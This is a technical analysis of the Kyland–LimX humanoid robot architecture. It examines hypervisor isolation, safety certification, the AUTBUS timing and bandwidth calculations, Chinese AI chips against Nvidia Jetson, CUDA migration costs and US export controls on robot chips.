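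The hardware that enforces isolation can itself cause delays. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, a 2025 paper, deals with interference in one such component, the IOMMU, which typically keeps recently used addresses in a small cache. If the AI chip sends many requests through the IOMMU, they can push out the entries for the robot's network card, which then has to wait while the IOMMU looks them up again.

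Rationing memory traffic is also harder with AI chips, because a hypervisor commonly measures it with counters inside the processor cores, which do not register what a graphics processor or AI chip reads directly. Controlling that traffic generally requires support in the chip's hardware. If the unnamed AI chip in the Yichang robot has its own memory, most of this contention disappears, but so does some of the saving from using a single chip.

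KLG Smartec's specification lists neither cache partitioning nor limits on memory traffic. Intewell may still have them, since specification pages can be incomplete, but KLG Smartec would have reason to advertise them. Intel is similarly vague about the *Real-Time Systems Hypervisor*, saying the only known limits on performance are "those imposed by the physical characteristics of the execution platform", which include a shared memory system.

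Heat can cause a similar problem. A chip that overheats under a heavy AI load lowers its clock speed. If the control cores drop from 2 gigahertz to 1.2, pure calculation that took 200 microseconds takes 333. A designer can avoid this by fixing the speed of the control cores and slowing only the AI, if the chip allows it.

### What does MaVIEW do?

Intewell runs control programs, and MaVIEW is Kyland's tool for creating them. 网易's *东土科技参展中国自动化学会成立65周年活动暨2026中国自动化大会* (2026), a promotional text about Kyland, describes MaVIEW as software that combines an AI's task understanding and planning with industrial control, so that the equipment carries out the AI's decisions. In a factory, an AI model would presumably break an instruction such as "remove the damaged parts" into steps, and MaVIEW would connect those steps to the programs that move the conveyor and the arm.

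Kyland keeps changing its name for this type of software. 东土科技's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), the summary of the company's annual report, calls MaVIEW "intelligent control tool software". By the September launch, Kyland was calling it a tool for AI agents, and in November it used both "software-defined control" tool and "physical AI" tool. "Software-defined" means that the control logic runs as a program on a general computer instead of on the dedicated controller that factories traditionally use.

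证券时报 reports that the product shared a technology prize with Siemens's MindSphere at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2020. That was more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so the prize is weak evidence for the agent functions that Kyland promotes now.

It's also unclear how much of the Yichang robot depends on MaVIEW, because the companies haven't explained this and LimX's own COSA already has many of the same functions. Engineers may have used MaVIEW only to set up the joints and the network, or it may run some of the robot's behaviour.

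### Which safety certificates does Intewell have?

At the launch, 证券时报 described Intewell as having many international functional-safety certificates. Functional safety means engineering a machine so that its protective functions work even when parts fail. The newspaper did not name a standard, level, software version or issuer, and KLG Smartec's specification page mentions no certificates.

Other suppliers are more specific:

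| Product | Version | Standard and level | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PikeOS (SYSGO) | 5.1.3, for ARMv8 processors | IEC 61508, SIL 3; EN 50128 and EN 50657, SIL 4 | TÜV Süd Rail |
| eMCOS POSIX (eSOL) | 3.0 | ISO 26262, ASIL D | SGS-TÜV Saar |
| Kvisor Cert (KylinSoft) | Not given | IEC 61508, SIL 3 | TÜV Süd |
| Intewell (Kyland) | Not given | Not given | Not given |

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety-related electronics, with levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. EN 50128 and EN 50657 apply to railways. ISO 26262 is for cars, and its strictest level is ASIL D.

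Kvisor Cert is the closest comparison because it is also a Chinese hypervisor. 中华网's *全球首款！国产Rust虚拟化软件拿下国际功能安全“黄金证书* (2026) reads like company publicity, but it explains well what a functional safety certificate involves. The assessors examine the design, code, development process, tests and how the company tracks faults. A manufacturer using certified software in a machine can reuse this evidence in its own safety case, which saves a lot of time.

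Kyland may well hold similar certificates. It lists functional safety among Intewell's abilities and rail, automotive electronics and aerospace among its uses, and customers in those industries often insist on certification. A certificate would be relevant to the robot only if it covered the parts of Intewell that the robot relies on. An operating system can have a certified real-time kernel but an uncertified hypervisor, in which case the certificate would not cover the separation between AI and control. SYSGO's certificate does cover that separation. Electronic Specifier's *New safety certifications for PikeOS 5.1.3* reports that it includes the function for running Linux and Android as guests, on a named type of processor. Kyland has not published an equivalent statement about the version in the Yichang robot.

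Even a certificate with the right scope would cover only part of the machine. eSOL (2025) says its certificate is for a "Safety Element out of Context", meaning that the assessors examined the software without a particular finished product in mind. In that case, according to the CentOS project, which works on the open-source basis of Red Hat's operating system for cars, the software supplier certifies the operating system, the chip maker certifies the hardware, and the car maker certifies the system as it works in the actual car. For a humanoid, LimX would be responsible for certifying the system in the actual robot.

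## How do commands reach the joints in time?

Intewell can help the balance program finish on time, but the results still have to reach the motors, and the joints' readings have to get back to the computer. *Single Pair Ethernet (SPE) for Humanoid In-Robot Network* (Mogensen, Keller and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical humanoid at 50 to 80 actuators, counting the hands. A separate cable for each actuator would make a thick bundle that has to bend with the waist, shoulders and hips, so robot makers usually let several joints share a line.

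If two devices send on the same wires at the same time, they garble each other's signals, so every bus needs a rule for taking turns.

On CAN, each message starts with a number. If two devices start sending at the same time, the one whose message has the lower number continues and the other tries again later. Urgent messages have low numbers and get through quickly, but the rest can wait a long time on a busy line. On EtherCAT, the computer sends one long message down a chain of joints. Each joint's chip reads its own command and adds the joint's reading as the message passes through, and the last joint sends the message back. On AUTBUS, devices send messages according to a timetable.

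A robot's joints have to act together. Machines with several motors usually do this in cycles, according to Analog Devices, an American chip maker. In each cycle, the controller sends every motor drive a new target, each drive recalculates its output, and all the drives apply their new values at the same instant. They can do this because their clocks are synchronized.

### The AUTBUS timetable

AUTBUS carries all its data over one pair of wires. It is Type 28 in the industrial network standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC (2023) defines a management node, which allocates the line's capacity, and terminal nodes, which send data within their allocated share. In a robot, the management node would presumably be part of the main computer, and the joints would be terminal nodes.

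In *基于时间敏感技术的异构工业物联网确定性传输方法*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain how devices share AUTBUS. They are at Shenyang University of Technology, and one also works for Kyland. AUTBUS uses OFDM, a method also used in Wi-Fi that spreads data over many frequencies at once. It divides time into short units called symbols, and 64 symbols make a frame. Within each symbol, one device can use the upper half of the frequencies while another uses the lower half, so each frame is a timetable with 64 columns and two rows. For each entry, an engineer sets the start, the length, the sender, the receiver and how often it repeats. A device can also request extra capacity for irregular data, such as an alarm.

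Engineers can choose from four speed modes. In the slowest, a symbol lasts 62.5 microseconds and a frame lasts 4 milliseconds. In the fastest, a symbol lasts 7.8 microseconds and a frame lasts 0.5 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues recommend the fast modes for real-time control over short distances, so a robot would probably use the fastest.

The timetable only works if the devices' clocks match. An ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose about 50 microseconds a second, so a joint could be a whole symbol early or late after 0.16 seconds without correction. AUTBUS corrects this in two steps. The management node first measures how long a signal takes to reach each device, and each device stores its own delay. The management node then sends out the time at which the current frame started, and each device adds its stored delay to that time and sets its clock to the result.

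According to Zhang and colleagues, AUTBUS carries up to 100 megabits a second over up to 500 metres, with up to 256 devices. KLG Smartec's *AUTBUS* gives a limit of 254 devices and presents the three maximums as available together, but adds that the possible number of devices depends on the cable's length and thickness. The distance and device limits hardly matter for a humanoid with a few metres of cable and 80 actuators.

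The data rate matters, and 100 megabits a second is a believable figure. In the fastest mode, the line has 160 frequencies, and each can carry 8 bits per symbol. That makes 1,280 bits every 7.8125 microseconds, or about 164 megabits a second. Some of this is used for error correction, which adds redundant bits so that the receiver can repair damaged data. The contents list of the IEC (2020) pre-standard includes several strengths of correction. The lightest leaves about 119 megabits a second, and reference signals and clock messages take some of that.

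Motors produce a lot of electrical noise, though, and on a noisy line AUTBUS has to put fewer bits on each frequency. With 4 bits per frequency instead of 8 and the strongest error correction listed, the rate drops to about 36 megabits a second.

### Is AUTBUS a kind of TSN?

证券时报's company report calls AUTBUS the world's first international standard for a two-wire broadband industrial bus "based on TSN". TSN (Time-Sensitive Networking) is a set of additions to Ethernet that guarantee when data will arrive.

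Ordinary Ethernet cannot guarantee that commands arrive in time. A full-sized packet of camera data occupies a 100-megabit line for about 120 microseconds, and a motor command that arrives just behind it has to wait. A Texas Instruments design for humanoids uses three Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN) standards to limit such delays. IEEE 802.1AS synchronizes the clocks, 802.1Qbv reserves time slots for particular kinds of traffic, and 802.1Qbu lets an urgent message interrupt a long one.

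AUTBUS shares TSN's central ideas of a common clock and reserved times, but it does not appear to implement the TSN standards. Zhang and colleagues write of "time-sensitive technology" and use a separate TSN switch to schedule the traffic between AUTBUS devices. The two parts of the AUTBUS standard that govern how devices take turns require implementers to follow the basic Ethernet standard, but none of the TSN standards. AUTBUS can carry ordinary Ethernet and internet traffic, but a TSN motor drive might not work if plugged straight into an AUTBUS line.

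The pre-standard came out in January 2020, a draft of the standard passed a committee vote in October 2021, and the final version followed in March 2023. The standard does not show whether a particular product is any good. IEC (2023) notes that the protocol document contains no compliance tests, and that the holders of the intellectual property restrict its use.

### Does 4 kilohertz fit?

紫牛新闻 reports the peak rate of 4 kilohertz, or one exchange every 250 microseconds, as a measured result but does not give the number of joints, the amount of data or the variation in timing. In their joint announcement in 财经网, the companies claim the first use of Chinese industrial-grade real-time communication in a humanoid but give no speed.

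Suppose the robot has 30 joints on the bus, and each receives 16 bytes and sends back 16 bytes per cycle, enough for a target position, a speed, a torque and some status information. The total is 960 bytes a cycle, or 30.7 megabits a second before overhead. The table shows how long different lines need to send 960 bytes. The rates for CAN, CAN FD (a newer, faster version of CAN), RS-485 and two-pair Ethernet come from one Texas Instruments document, and the maximum of 1,000 megabits a second for single-pair Ethernet comes from another.

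| Line | Megabits per second | Wire pairs | Microseconds for 960 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 1 | 1 | 7,680 |
| CAN FD | 10 | 1 | 768 |
| RS-485 | 20 | 1 | 384 |
| Two-pair Ethernet (used by EtherCAT) | 100 | 2 | 77 |
| AUTBUS | 100 | 1 | 77 |
| Single-pair Ethernet | 1,000 | 1 | 8 |

So AUTBUS can carry the data at its full rate with more than two thirds of its capacity to spare. At 36 megabits a second, the data would barely fit, and message headers could push it over the limit.

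The timetable must also have room for every message. In the fastest mode, 250 microseconds is 32 symbols, or half a frame, so each joint would need two entries per frame. Half a frame has 64 entries, counting both rows. After light error correction, an entry holds about 58 bytes, so each of the 30 replies would fit in one entry. The management node could broadcast all 480 bytes of commands in nine more, leaving 25 for clock messages and other overhead. But if each joint first had to send a reference signal in a separate entry, the replies would take 60 entries and the commands would no longer fit. Zhang and colleagues describe reference signals within the data, but don't say how much room they would take in a robot.

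By the same calculation, 80 actuators would need 82 megabits a second and send 80 replies for 64 entries, so one line could not run at 4 kilohertz. A robot could avoid this by giving each hand a single connection to the bus.

As with the 100 megabits, I would conclude that 4 kilohertz is believable for about 30 joints, but the published research does not demonstrate it. Zhang and colleagues give AUTBUS's minimum cycle as 8 milliseconds, which would allow only 125 exchanges a second. This conflicts with their table, in which the fastest frame takes half a millisecond. The 8 milliseconds may be a slip for 8 microseconds, since the shortest symbol lasts 7.8 microseconds. They tested one control device with two field devices, measuring signal quality and the share of faulty packets. Although they conclude that AUTBUS delivers data deterministically, they did not measure delay.

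It is also unclear how the Yichang robot's motors connect to AUTBUS. KLG Smartec sells ABN300 series converters, which link an AUTBUS line to devices with Ethernet, CAN or RS-485. According to IEB Media (2024), any of these converters can serve as the line's master. Converters would let LimX keep its existing motor drives, but commands would then travel from the converter to the drive only as fast as the older connection allows.

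### Why one CAN line is too slow

Classic CAN, at 1 megabit a second, is too slow to run 30 joints at 4 kilohertz. It can send 250 bits in each 250-microsecond cycle, but the data for all 30 joints takes 7,680 bits. Message overhead widens the gap, because a CAN message carrying the maximum 8 bytes of data takes at least 111 bits. Sending 16 bytes each way takes four messages per joint, or at least 444 microseconds, so even a line with a single joint could not reach 4 kilohertz. With all 30 joints on one line, each cycle would take more than 13 milliseconds, so the line could run only about 75 cycles a second.

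Robot makers get around this by sending less data and using more lines. The Berkeley Humanoid Lite, for example, uses four. If each command and each reply fits into 8 bytes, the two messages for a joint take 222 to 270 microseconds in total, depending on how many extra bits CAN inserts to keep the devices in step. One line can then update all six joints of a leg 600 to 750 times a second, which is enough for many walking robots.

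CAN FD allows up to 64 bytes per message and sends the data faster than classic CAN. The beginning and end of each message still go at the slower rate, because that is when devices compete for the line. A 16-byte message takes roughly 45 to 50 microseconds, so one line can serve about ten joints 1,000 times a second. At 4,000 times a second it could serve only two, so a 30-joint robot would need 15 lines.

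### A generation ahead of what?

紫牛新闻 reports a "generational" improvement over traditional foreign architectures. This is fair for the bus when compared with classic CAN, because AUTBUS has 100 times the data rate.

EtherCAT, a much older design with the same data rate, can run shorter cycles than Kyland's 250 microseconds. In the 30-joint example, its data take 77 microseconds and each joint typically adds about another microsecond as it passes the message on, so the whole cycle takes around 110 microseconds. The EtherCAT Technology Group, which promotes the standard, has long advertised cycles of 100 microseconds for 100 motors with 8 bytes each way. That is a promotional figure too, but it is two and a half times as fast as Kyland's, for more motors. The robots in research papers often run EtherCAT at only 1 kilohertz, as AthenaZero does, probably because their control programs don't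 need more.

Other foreign networks are faster still. Electronic Specifier's *ESD March 2025 Embedded World Issue* (2025) describes SORTE, a Texas Instruments protocol that can reach cycle times of 4 microseconds, presumably with few devices and little data.

AUTBUS is unusual in letting many devices share one pair of wires at 100 megabits a second. The single-pair Ethernet versions that run at 100 or 1,000 megabits connect only two devices, so a chain of joints needs a small switch in each joint. 10BASE-T1S, the version that lets many devices share a pair, runs at 10 megabits. AUTBUS's faster shared pair is a useful advance in wiring, but it doesn't make the robot a generation faster.

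### What a faster bus does for the robot

A joint turning at 10 radians a second, which is fast for a humanoid, moves 0.01 radians in 1 millisecond and 0.0025 radians in 250 microseconds. At the end of a 40-centimetre lower leg, that is 4 millimetres and 1 millimetre. Updating every 250 microseconds (4 kilohertz) instead of every millisecond (1 kilohertz) gives the computer more recent readings and gets its commands to the joint sooner.

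A shorter delay helps most when the central computer has to damp fast vibrations. If a leg vibrates 50 times a second, a delay of 1 millisecond is a twentieth of each vibration, which makes the correction noticeably late, while a delay of 250 microseconds is an eightieth. A faster bus can allow stiffer, more precise movement if the control program also runs faster than the usual 1,000 times a second.

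The motor drive adds its own delay. In a separate article on EtherCAT and similar networks, Analog Devices points out that a motor controller's timers and sensors have built-in delays, and that designers have neglected to synchronise them with the network. These delays now limit performance more than the network does. A drive that updates its output 10,000 times a second can hold a new command for up to 100 microseconds before using it, however quickly the command arrived.

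Vision and AI take far longer. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, and in that time the same joint could turn 0.33 radians, or 19 degrees. A planner like the one in Figure's Helix produces a new plan about every 125 milliseconds. Moving from a 1-kilohertz bus to a 4-kilohertz one shortens each bus cycle by 0.75 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time between plans. 紫牛新闻 says that for the Yichang robot "thinking is acting", but the bus would not speed up the AI's computation. The coordination of vision and control "within milliseconds" can only refer to passing on a result that the vision system has already computed.

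### Lighter cables and broken wires

Mogensen and colleagues write that single-pair cables suit humanoids because they are thinner and lighter, bend more tightly and last longer in a moving joint, where a cable may have to survive millions of bends. Their employers sell such cables, chips and connectors, but the physical argument is sound. It applies equally to AUTBUS, which KLG Smartec says can use the same cables and connectors.

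The weight saving is probably small. If the second pair in an EtherCAT cable weighs 10 grams a metre and the robot has 20 metres of cable, removing it saves 200 grams, or about 0.4% of a 55-kilogram robot. The motors still need thick power cables. Mogensen and colleagues recommend separate wires for high-power actuators because a data pair can deliver only about 50 watts. The space saved inside a crowded shoulder or wrist may matter more to a designer than the weight saved.

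If a joint on an EtherCAT chain loses power, it stops passing messages on, and the joints beyond it lose contact with the computer. On a shared line such as AUTBUS, the signal runs along the copper past each joint, so the other joints can usually still receive commands. AUTBUS should therefore cope well with the joint power cut that 中金在线's *自主可控践行科技报国，物理AI筑牢安全底座* (2026) describes as part of the robot's security test.

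A cut in the line is harder to tolerate. The joints beyond the cut lose contact, and the broken end can reflect signals that disrupt communication with the joints still connected. A short circuit between the two wires can stop all communication on the line, as can a faulty joint that sends outside its allotted time. AUTBUS can also run as a ring, which gives signals a second route around a single cut but requires extra cable. IEC describes a partial mesh that can route around most broken connections, but adds that installers commonly connect the devices without such spare routes.

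With EtherCAT, makers can similarly close the chain into a ring or split it into branches with a junction. ASIX's *Best Communication and Drive Solutions for Humanoid Robots* (2025) presents both chains and junctions as suitable for humanoids, though ASIX sells chips for this purpose. Separate CAN lines also limit the damage from a fault, so a short circuit in the left arm leaves the legs working. A robot with all its joints on one AUTBUS pair would lose that protection, so a careful designer might use two or more pairs, which would save less cable. The companies have not published the Yichang robot's wiring plan, including whether it uses a line or a ring.

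## Can Chinese AI chips replace Nvidia's in a humanoid robot?

Kyland's "AI processor chip" is the only one of the architecture's four parts without a name. Kyland hasn't disclosed the chip's maker, model, computing power or place of manufacture, and the launch reports in 证券时报, 紫牛新闻 and 新华网 don't give them either.

The AI chip could come from Moore Threads, Hygon, Rockchip or a company with no public link to Kyland. Moore Threads, a Beijing designer of graphics processors, helped found Kyland's industry alliance in the month of the launch. Hygon, another Chinese chip designer, backed Intewell in 2025, and LimX's Oli already contains a Rockchip RK3588. The choice of chip would make a large difference to computing speed, because Chinese chips for robots range from 6 trillion operations a second to a claimed 1,500 trillion, and "AI processor chip" could describe any of them.

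### What the chip has to do

A humanoid's AI chip runs the robot's planning models. A data centre could run bigger ones, but then a weak wireless signal could leave the robot without a plan, so makers want at least the essential models on board.

The chip's memory has to hold the whole model. If each parameter takes one byte (8 bits), a model with 4 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes, plus room for camera images and other programs. As with Figure's Helix, the chip reads all the parameters on every run, so memory speed matters as well as size.

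Makers advertise computing power more than any other figure, usually in TOPS (trillions of operations per second), but it is easy to misread. NVIDIA advertises 2,070 trillion operations per second for the Jetson T5000, the module in Unitree's H2 Plus. That figure assumes 4-bit numbers and "sparsity", a technique that skips half the multiplications in a model that developers have prepared for it. Without sparsity, the figure is 1,035 trillion with 4-bit numbers and 517 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

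The T5000 draws between 40 and 130 watts, and the upper figure is about 40% of the H2 Plus's average power use. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the robot has to get rid of through a small, crowded torso.

The table compares the main options using 8-bit numbers without sparsity where possible.

| Computer | Trillions of operations per second | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (GB per second) | Power (watts) |
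|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson T5000 | 517 | 128 | 273 | 40–130 |
| Nvidia Jetson T4000 | 300 | 64 | 273 | 40–70 |
| Nvidia Jetson T3000 | about 216 | 32 | 273 | about half the T5000's |
| Nvidia Jetson T2000 | about 100 | 16 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nvidia Orin NX | 50 | 16 | 102 | 10–25 |
| Rockchip RK3588 | 6 | up to 32 | about 34 | roughly 10 |
| D-Robotics S600 | 560 (may include sparsity) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
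| MScape T series | up to 1,500 (number of bits unclear) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Nvidia announced the T3000 and T2000 in July 2026 and plans to sell them from early 2027. Their figures in the table are based on the assumption that Nvidia's 4-bit totals include sparsity, as they do for the larger modules.

A model's speed does not rise in proportion to computing power. Nvidia rates its Thor developer kit, which contains a T5000, at up to 7.5 times the AI computing power of the older Jetson AGX Orin. But in Nvidia's own tests, eleven models ran only 1.3 to 4.9 times as fast on Thor. The language model Llama 3.1 8B ran 1.34 times as fast, almost exactly the ratio between the two computers' memory speeds. GR00T N1.5, a model that controls robots, ran 2.7 times as fast.

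### Does a 4-billion-parameter model fit?

Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Edge, a model for robots, has 4 billion parameters. Suppose a model of that size uses one byte per parameter and has to produce a plan every 125 milliseconds, about as often as the planner in Figure's Helix. Suppose the camera images and the instruction come to 600 tokens, the small pieces that such models split their input into. The model processes all 600 tokens in one pass, then needs five more passes to write the plan. Real models vary a lot in how many tokens and passes they use.

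Memory size isn't a problem, since 4 gigabytes fit on every chip in the table with a known capacity. Speed is harder. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the first pass needs

2 × 4 billion × 600 = 4.8 trillion operations.

The Orin NX, which the education version of Oli uses for perception, can do the pass that needs the most calculation in 96 milliseconds. The other five passes need much less, but the chip still has to read all 4 gigabytes for each one, which takes 39 milliseconds each time. The total for the six passes is 96 + 5 × 39 = 291 milliseconds, more than twice the limit.

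On the T5000, the first pass needs 9 milliseconds for calculation but 15 to read the parameters, so the chip spends part of the time waiting for its memory. All six passes take 88 milliseconds, which meets the target. The T3000 has less than half the computing power but the same memory speed, and it needs 95 milliseconds. This is consistent with NVIDIA's claim that the two modules perform similarly on models of this kind.

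The RK3588 would take 800 milliseconds for the first pass and 118 for each later one, for a total of about 1.4 seconds. A robot could take that long to choose which box to pick up next, but it could hardly react in time to catch a box that slips.

All these times are best cases. At half its theoretical speed, the T5000 would need 176 milliseconds and miss the target, so the developers would have to shrink the model or store its parameters in 4 bits.

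Any chip running this model has to read 4 gigabytes six times in 125 milliseconds, which requires a memory speed of at least 192 gigabytes a second. A chip with slower memory would be too slow even if it could do 1,500 trillion operations a second.

### What Chinese companies offer

证券时报 reports that UBTECH and Unitree robots use the RK3588. In at least the G1 and Oli, it controls motion, which is a different job from that of Nvidia's modules. ResearchInChina's *Embodied AI (Humanoid Robot) Main Control SoC Research Report, 2026* (2026) says robots need 200 to 500 TOPS of computing power today, rising to 500 to 1,000. ResearchInChina sells market reports and its figures are probably loose, but the RK3588 has only 6 TOPS. It can replace a foreign processor for balance and run small vision models, but it can't replace a Jetson T5000.

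The S600 is a more serious competitor. Its maker, D-Robotics, has advertised 560 trillion operations a second, which would match the T5000 if the figure excludes sparsity. The S600 is also the main chip in Tiangong 3.0, a full-size humanoid from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center. According to Gasgoo's *Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics* (2026), the two organisations spent more than a year on joint testing and planned to start mass production and delivery in the second half of 2026. The robot's developers also influenced the chip's design.

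To run their AI model on the S600, the developers compressed it to less than 20% of its original size by simplifying its structure and using distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. In the example above, cutting the model from 4 billion parameters to 800 million would reduce the Orin NX's time from 291 milliseconds to 58, well within the limit, but the RK3588 would still take 278 milliseconds.

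Developers compress models for Nvidia's chips too, so the compression doesn't necessarily mean that the S600 is weak. Nvidia reports that, to save money, UBTECH and the German company Agile Robots changed their software to use up to 15 gigabytes less memory, which let them switch from the 64-gigabyte version of the AGX Orin to the 32-gigabyte one. The S600 result would be more informative with a comparison of how often the compressed and original models complete the same tasks, since a small model can work well on a familiar production line but fail when someone moves the shelves.

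MScape, a Shanghai company, sells computers with Nvidia's chips (the N series) and with Chinese ones (the T series). I-Connect007 reports that the T series delivers up to 1,500 TOPS of "dense" computing power, meaning without sparsity. That would be nearly three times the T5000's figure if measured with 8-bit numbers, or about one and a half times if measured with 4-bit numbers. The text reads like promotion, and without the memory speed, the figure is a poor guide to how fast a large model would run.

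In August, MScape released two T-series products for humanoids, the T300 for decisions and the T81 for motion. In a China Daily article republished by CCPIT, its founder, Sun Bo, said the Nvidia-based N series gives robot makers "a path to faster deployment using familiar tools". He also said the company wasn't asking for 100% localisation. MScape reports more than 200 customers and one order of over 1,000 units, but those numbers cover all its products, so it's unclear how many customers chose Chinese chips. MScape still offers the N series, which suggests many customers still want Nvidia.

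Moore Threads mostly makes processors for graphics and data centres. Its Yangtze chip (长江), introduced in December 2025 for laptops and small devices, offers 50 TOPS. That is about as much as the Orin NX without sparsity, so the chip would be a natural candidate to replace the Nvidia module in a robot like Oli. For the Yichang robot, this is only a weak guess.

The most ambitious project is a joint venture between UBTECH and MetaX, a Shanghai maker of graphics processors. They formed it in June 2026 to design a chip specifically for robots, according to 财联社's *从“造壳”到“造脑”* (2026). Each company owns 35.01% of the venture, which has registered capital of 100 million yuan (about $14 million). They plan to send the first design to a factory in the second half of 2027 and start mass production in 2028.

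财联社 argues that a purpose-built chip could beat Nvidia's chips, which it describes as general AI accelerators that suit robots imperfectly. That argument is weaker than it was a few years ago, because Nvidia designed Jetson Thor, the family that includes the T5000, for robots. Thor has direct connections for many cameras and can reserve part of its graphics processor for urgent work. A new chip could still be cheaper or use less power, particularly if UBTECH's engineers know which functions a factory robot never uses.

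江夏 (2026) argues in *优必选与沐曦联手造芯，人形机器人“国产大脑”时代开启？* that robot AI is changing so quickly that a chip designed now may suit models that are outdated by 2028, but a company that waits for the technology to settle may enter the market too late. 江夏 also doubts that the money will last, since 100 million yuan covers only the early work on an advanced chip. The parent companies can afford more. UBTECH had 4.92 billion yuan in cash at the end of 2025, and MetaX raised about 4.2 billion when it went public, but it is unclear whether they would keep paying if the first chip failed.

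Chinese chips are already good enough for balance and motor control. They can probably also run compressed AI models in a working humanoid, if Tiangong 3.0 performs as its makers say. It is still unclear whether any of them can match a T5000 on a large model. The available figures for the S600 and the T series are advertised maximums, and a comparison would require running the same model on both chips and measuring the delay and power.

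### The cost of leaving CUDA

Developers would be slow to adopt even a chip as fast as Nvidia's. Most AI researchers write and test their models on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on its graphics processors, which dates from 2007. Nvidia has added many robotics tools on top of CUDA, including Isaac for simulation and perception, TensorRT for speeding up finished models, and Holoscan for moving sensor data straight into the graphics processor's memory. Nvidia says more than 2 million developers use its robotics software and that it has more than 1,000 partner companies.

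A robot maker that switches to a Chinese chip can usually keep its AI model's parameters, but it has to convert the model into a form the new chip can run. Chip makers supply tools for this, such as Rockchip's RKNN. Simple vision models often convert without much trouble. The newest robot models are harder to convert because they may contain operations the tool doesn't support.

Suppose the tool can't convert five operations in the model from the earlier example. The chip's ordinary processor cores could do them instead, but the data would have to travel there and back. If each round trip took 3 milliseconds, the five would add 15 milliseconds to a pass and 90 to a plan with six passes. That would leave only 35 of the 125 milliseconds allowed for everything else, so engineers would have to write the missing operations themselves.

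The new chip may also store numbers differently. If the developers used 16-bit numbers and the chip works best with 8-bit ones, they have to round the model's parameters. The rounding errors are usually small, but they can add up over the model's layers, so a hand might close a few millimetres from a cup's handle. Developers can correct much of this with further training, but they have to test the robot again because a model that scores well on stored images may behave differently once its own movements determine what the camera sees next.

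The company also has to rewrite any camera or mapping software it wrote directly in CUDA. Moore Threads and MetaX offer programming tools modelled on CUDA that reduce this work but can't remove it entirely, because code tuned for one processor's memory often runs slowly on another's.

For this reason, 江夏 treats working hardware as only a minimum requirement for the UBTECH–MetaX chip. To succeed commercially, the chip would have to run the main software frameworks for robot models, and not only in UBTECH's own demonstrations.

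A company that puts a Chinese chip in its robot may still need Nvidia's chips to train the model. Developers train large models in data centres before copying them to the robot, and 财联社 reports that Chinese humanoid makers use Nvidia's computing power there as well. LimX could have trained the Yichang robot's model on Nvidia chips even if the robot itself has a Chinese one, but it has not disclosed how it trained the model.

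### Can Chinese robot makers still buy Nvidia's chips?

As of early December 2026, Chinese robot makers can apparently still buy Nvidia's Jetson modules. These fall outside the main US restrictions, which target data-centre chips. In June, 财联社 wrote that chips for running AI inside machines had not yet become a main target. Unitree's partnership with Nvidia, which gave the H2 Plus its Jetson T5000 module, also dates from June.

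The T5000 uses Blackwell, the same generation of technology as Nvidia's restricted data-centre chips. The US government has allowed Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and ZTE to buy the older H200, but not Blackwell chips (Ferreira, *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*, 2026).

The way the US measures chips probably explains the difference. Under rules from October 2023, the Commerce Department multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second, without sparsity, by how many bits each number uses. The T5000 scores 1,035 × 4 = 4,140, and the T3000 would score only about 1,730. For chips not designed or marketed for data centres, the restrictions start at 4,800. The T5000 therefore seems to be about 14% below the limit, and a modestly lower limit could restrict it.

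That tightening may be coming. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) reported that US officials were considering rules for Jetson but had not decided which models, if any, to include. It listed the Jetson Nano and Orin among the models that might be covered. EconoTimes is a minor outlet and named no officials, so the report needs confirmation. A slightly lower limit would not cover Orin, because even the AGX Orin scores only about 1,100. To cover it, officials would have to restrict chips for robots as a category, or set the limit so low that it also caught many ordinary graphics cards.

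The political mood in Washington makes new restrictions more likely. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes a debate over whether the US is doing enough to keep advanced chips from China. White House adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that the US would tighten controls if such chips had reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

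Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had announced a temporary rule on the use of advanced chips through data centres abroad (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026). Chinese companies had been using partners in Southeast Asia to get around the export controls (Wright, *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*, 2026). The rule doesn't stop anyone from putting a Jetson in a robot. It could make training harder, though robot models are usually much smaller than the advanced models the rule targets.

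The Pentagon recently put Unitree on a list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Such a listing can come before tougher measures, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots to protect US AI buildout* (2026). The ban in the headline applies to the robots, so replacing the Nvidia module with a Chinese chip would not by itself reopen the American market.

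China has its own controls. Ferreira reports that Beijing has the final say on H200 purchases, even when Washington approves them. For robots, though, the Chinese government has mostly set goals. CCPIT cites an industry ministry guideline that calls for a secure and reliable supply chain by 2027. The guideline doesn't ban Jetson, but companies hoping to sell robots to state-owned factories have a reason to follow it.

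A sudden US restriction on Jetson would therefore hurt Chinese robot makers most in the next year or two. UBTECH doesn't expect its own chip until 2028. Until then, it would have to use up its stock of Nvidia modules, or move its software to a chip such as the S600 and retest its robots.

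## What did the security test show?

The developers say that a Chinese architecture secures supply and also makes robots harder to attack. Their evidence for the second claim is one test by staff of the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center (国家工业信息安全发展研究中心). In the CCTV text, 许 and 魏 write that conventional robots suffered circuit failures, sudden shutdowns and loss of control under joint damage, network attack and virus implantation, while the new robot passed "stringent" safety tests and kept operating safely.

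许 and 魏 introduce this with 据了解, "it is understood", and don't name their source. 证券时报 prints nearly the same sentence as plain fact.

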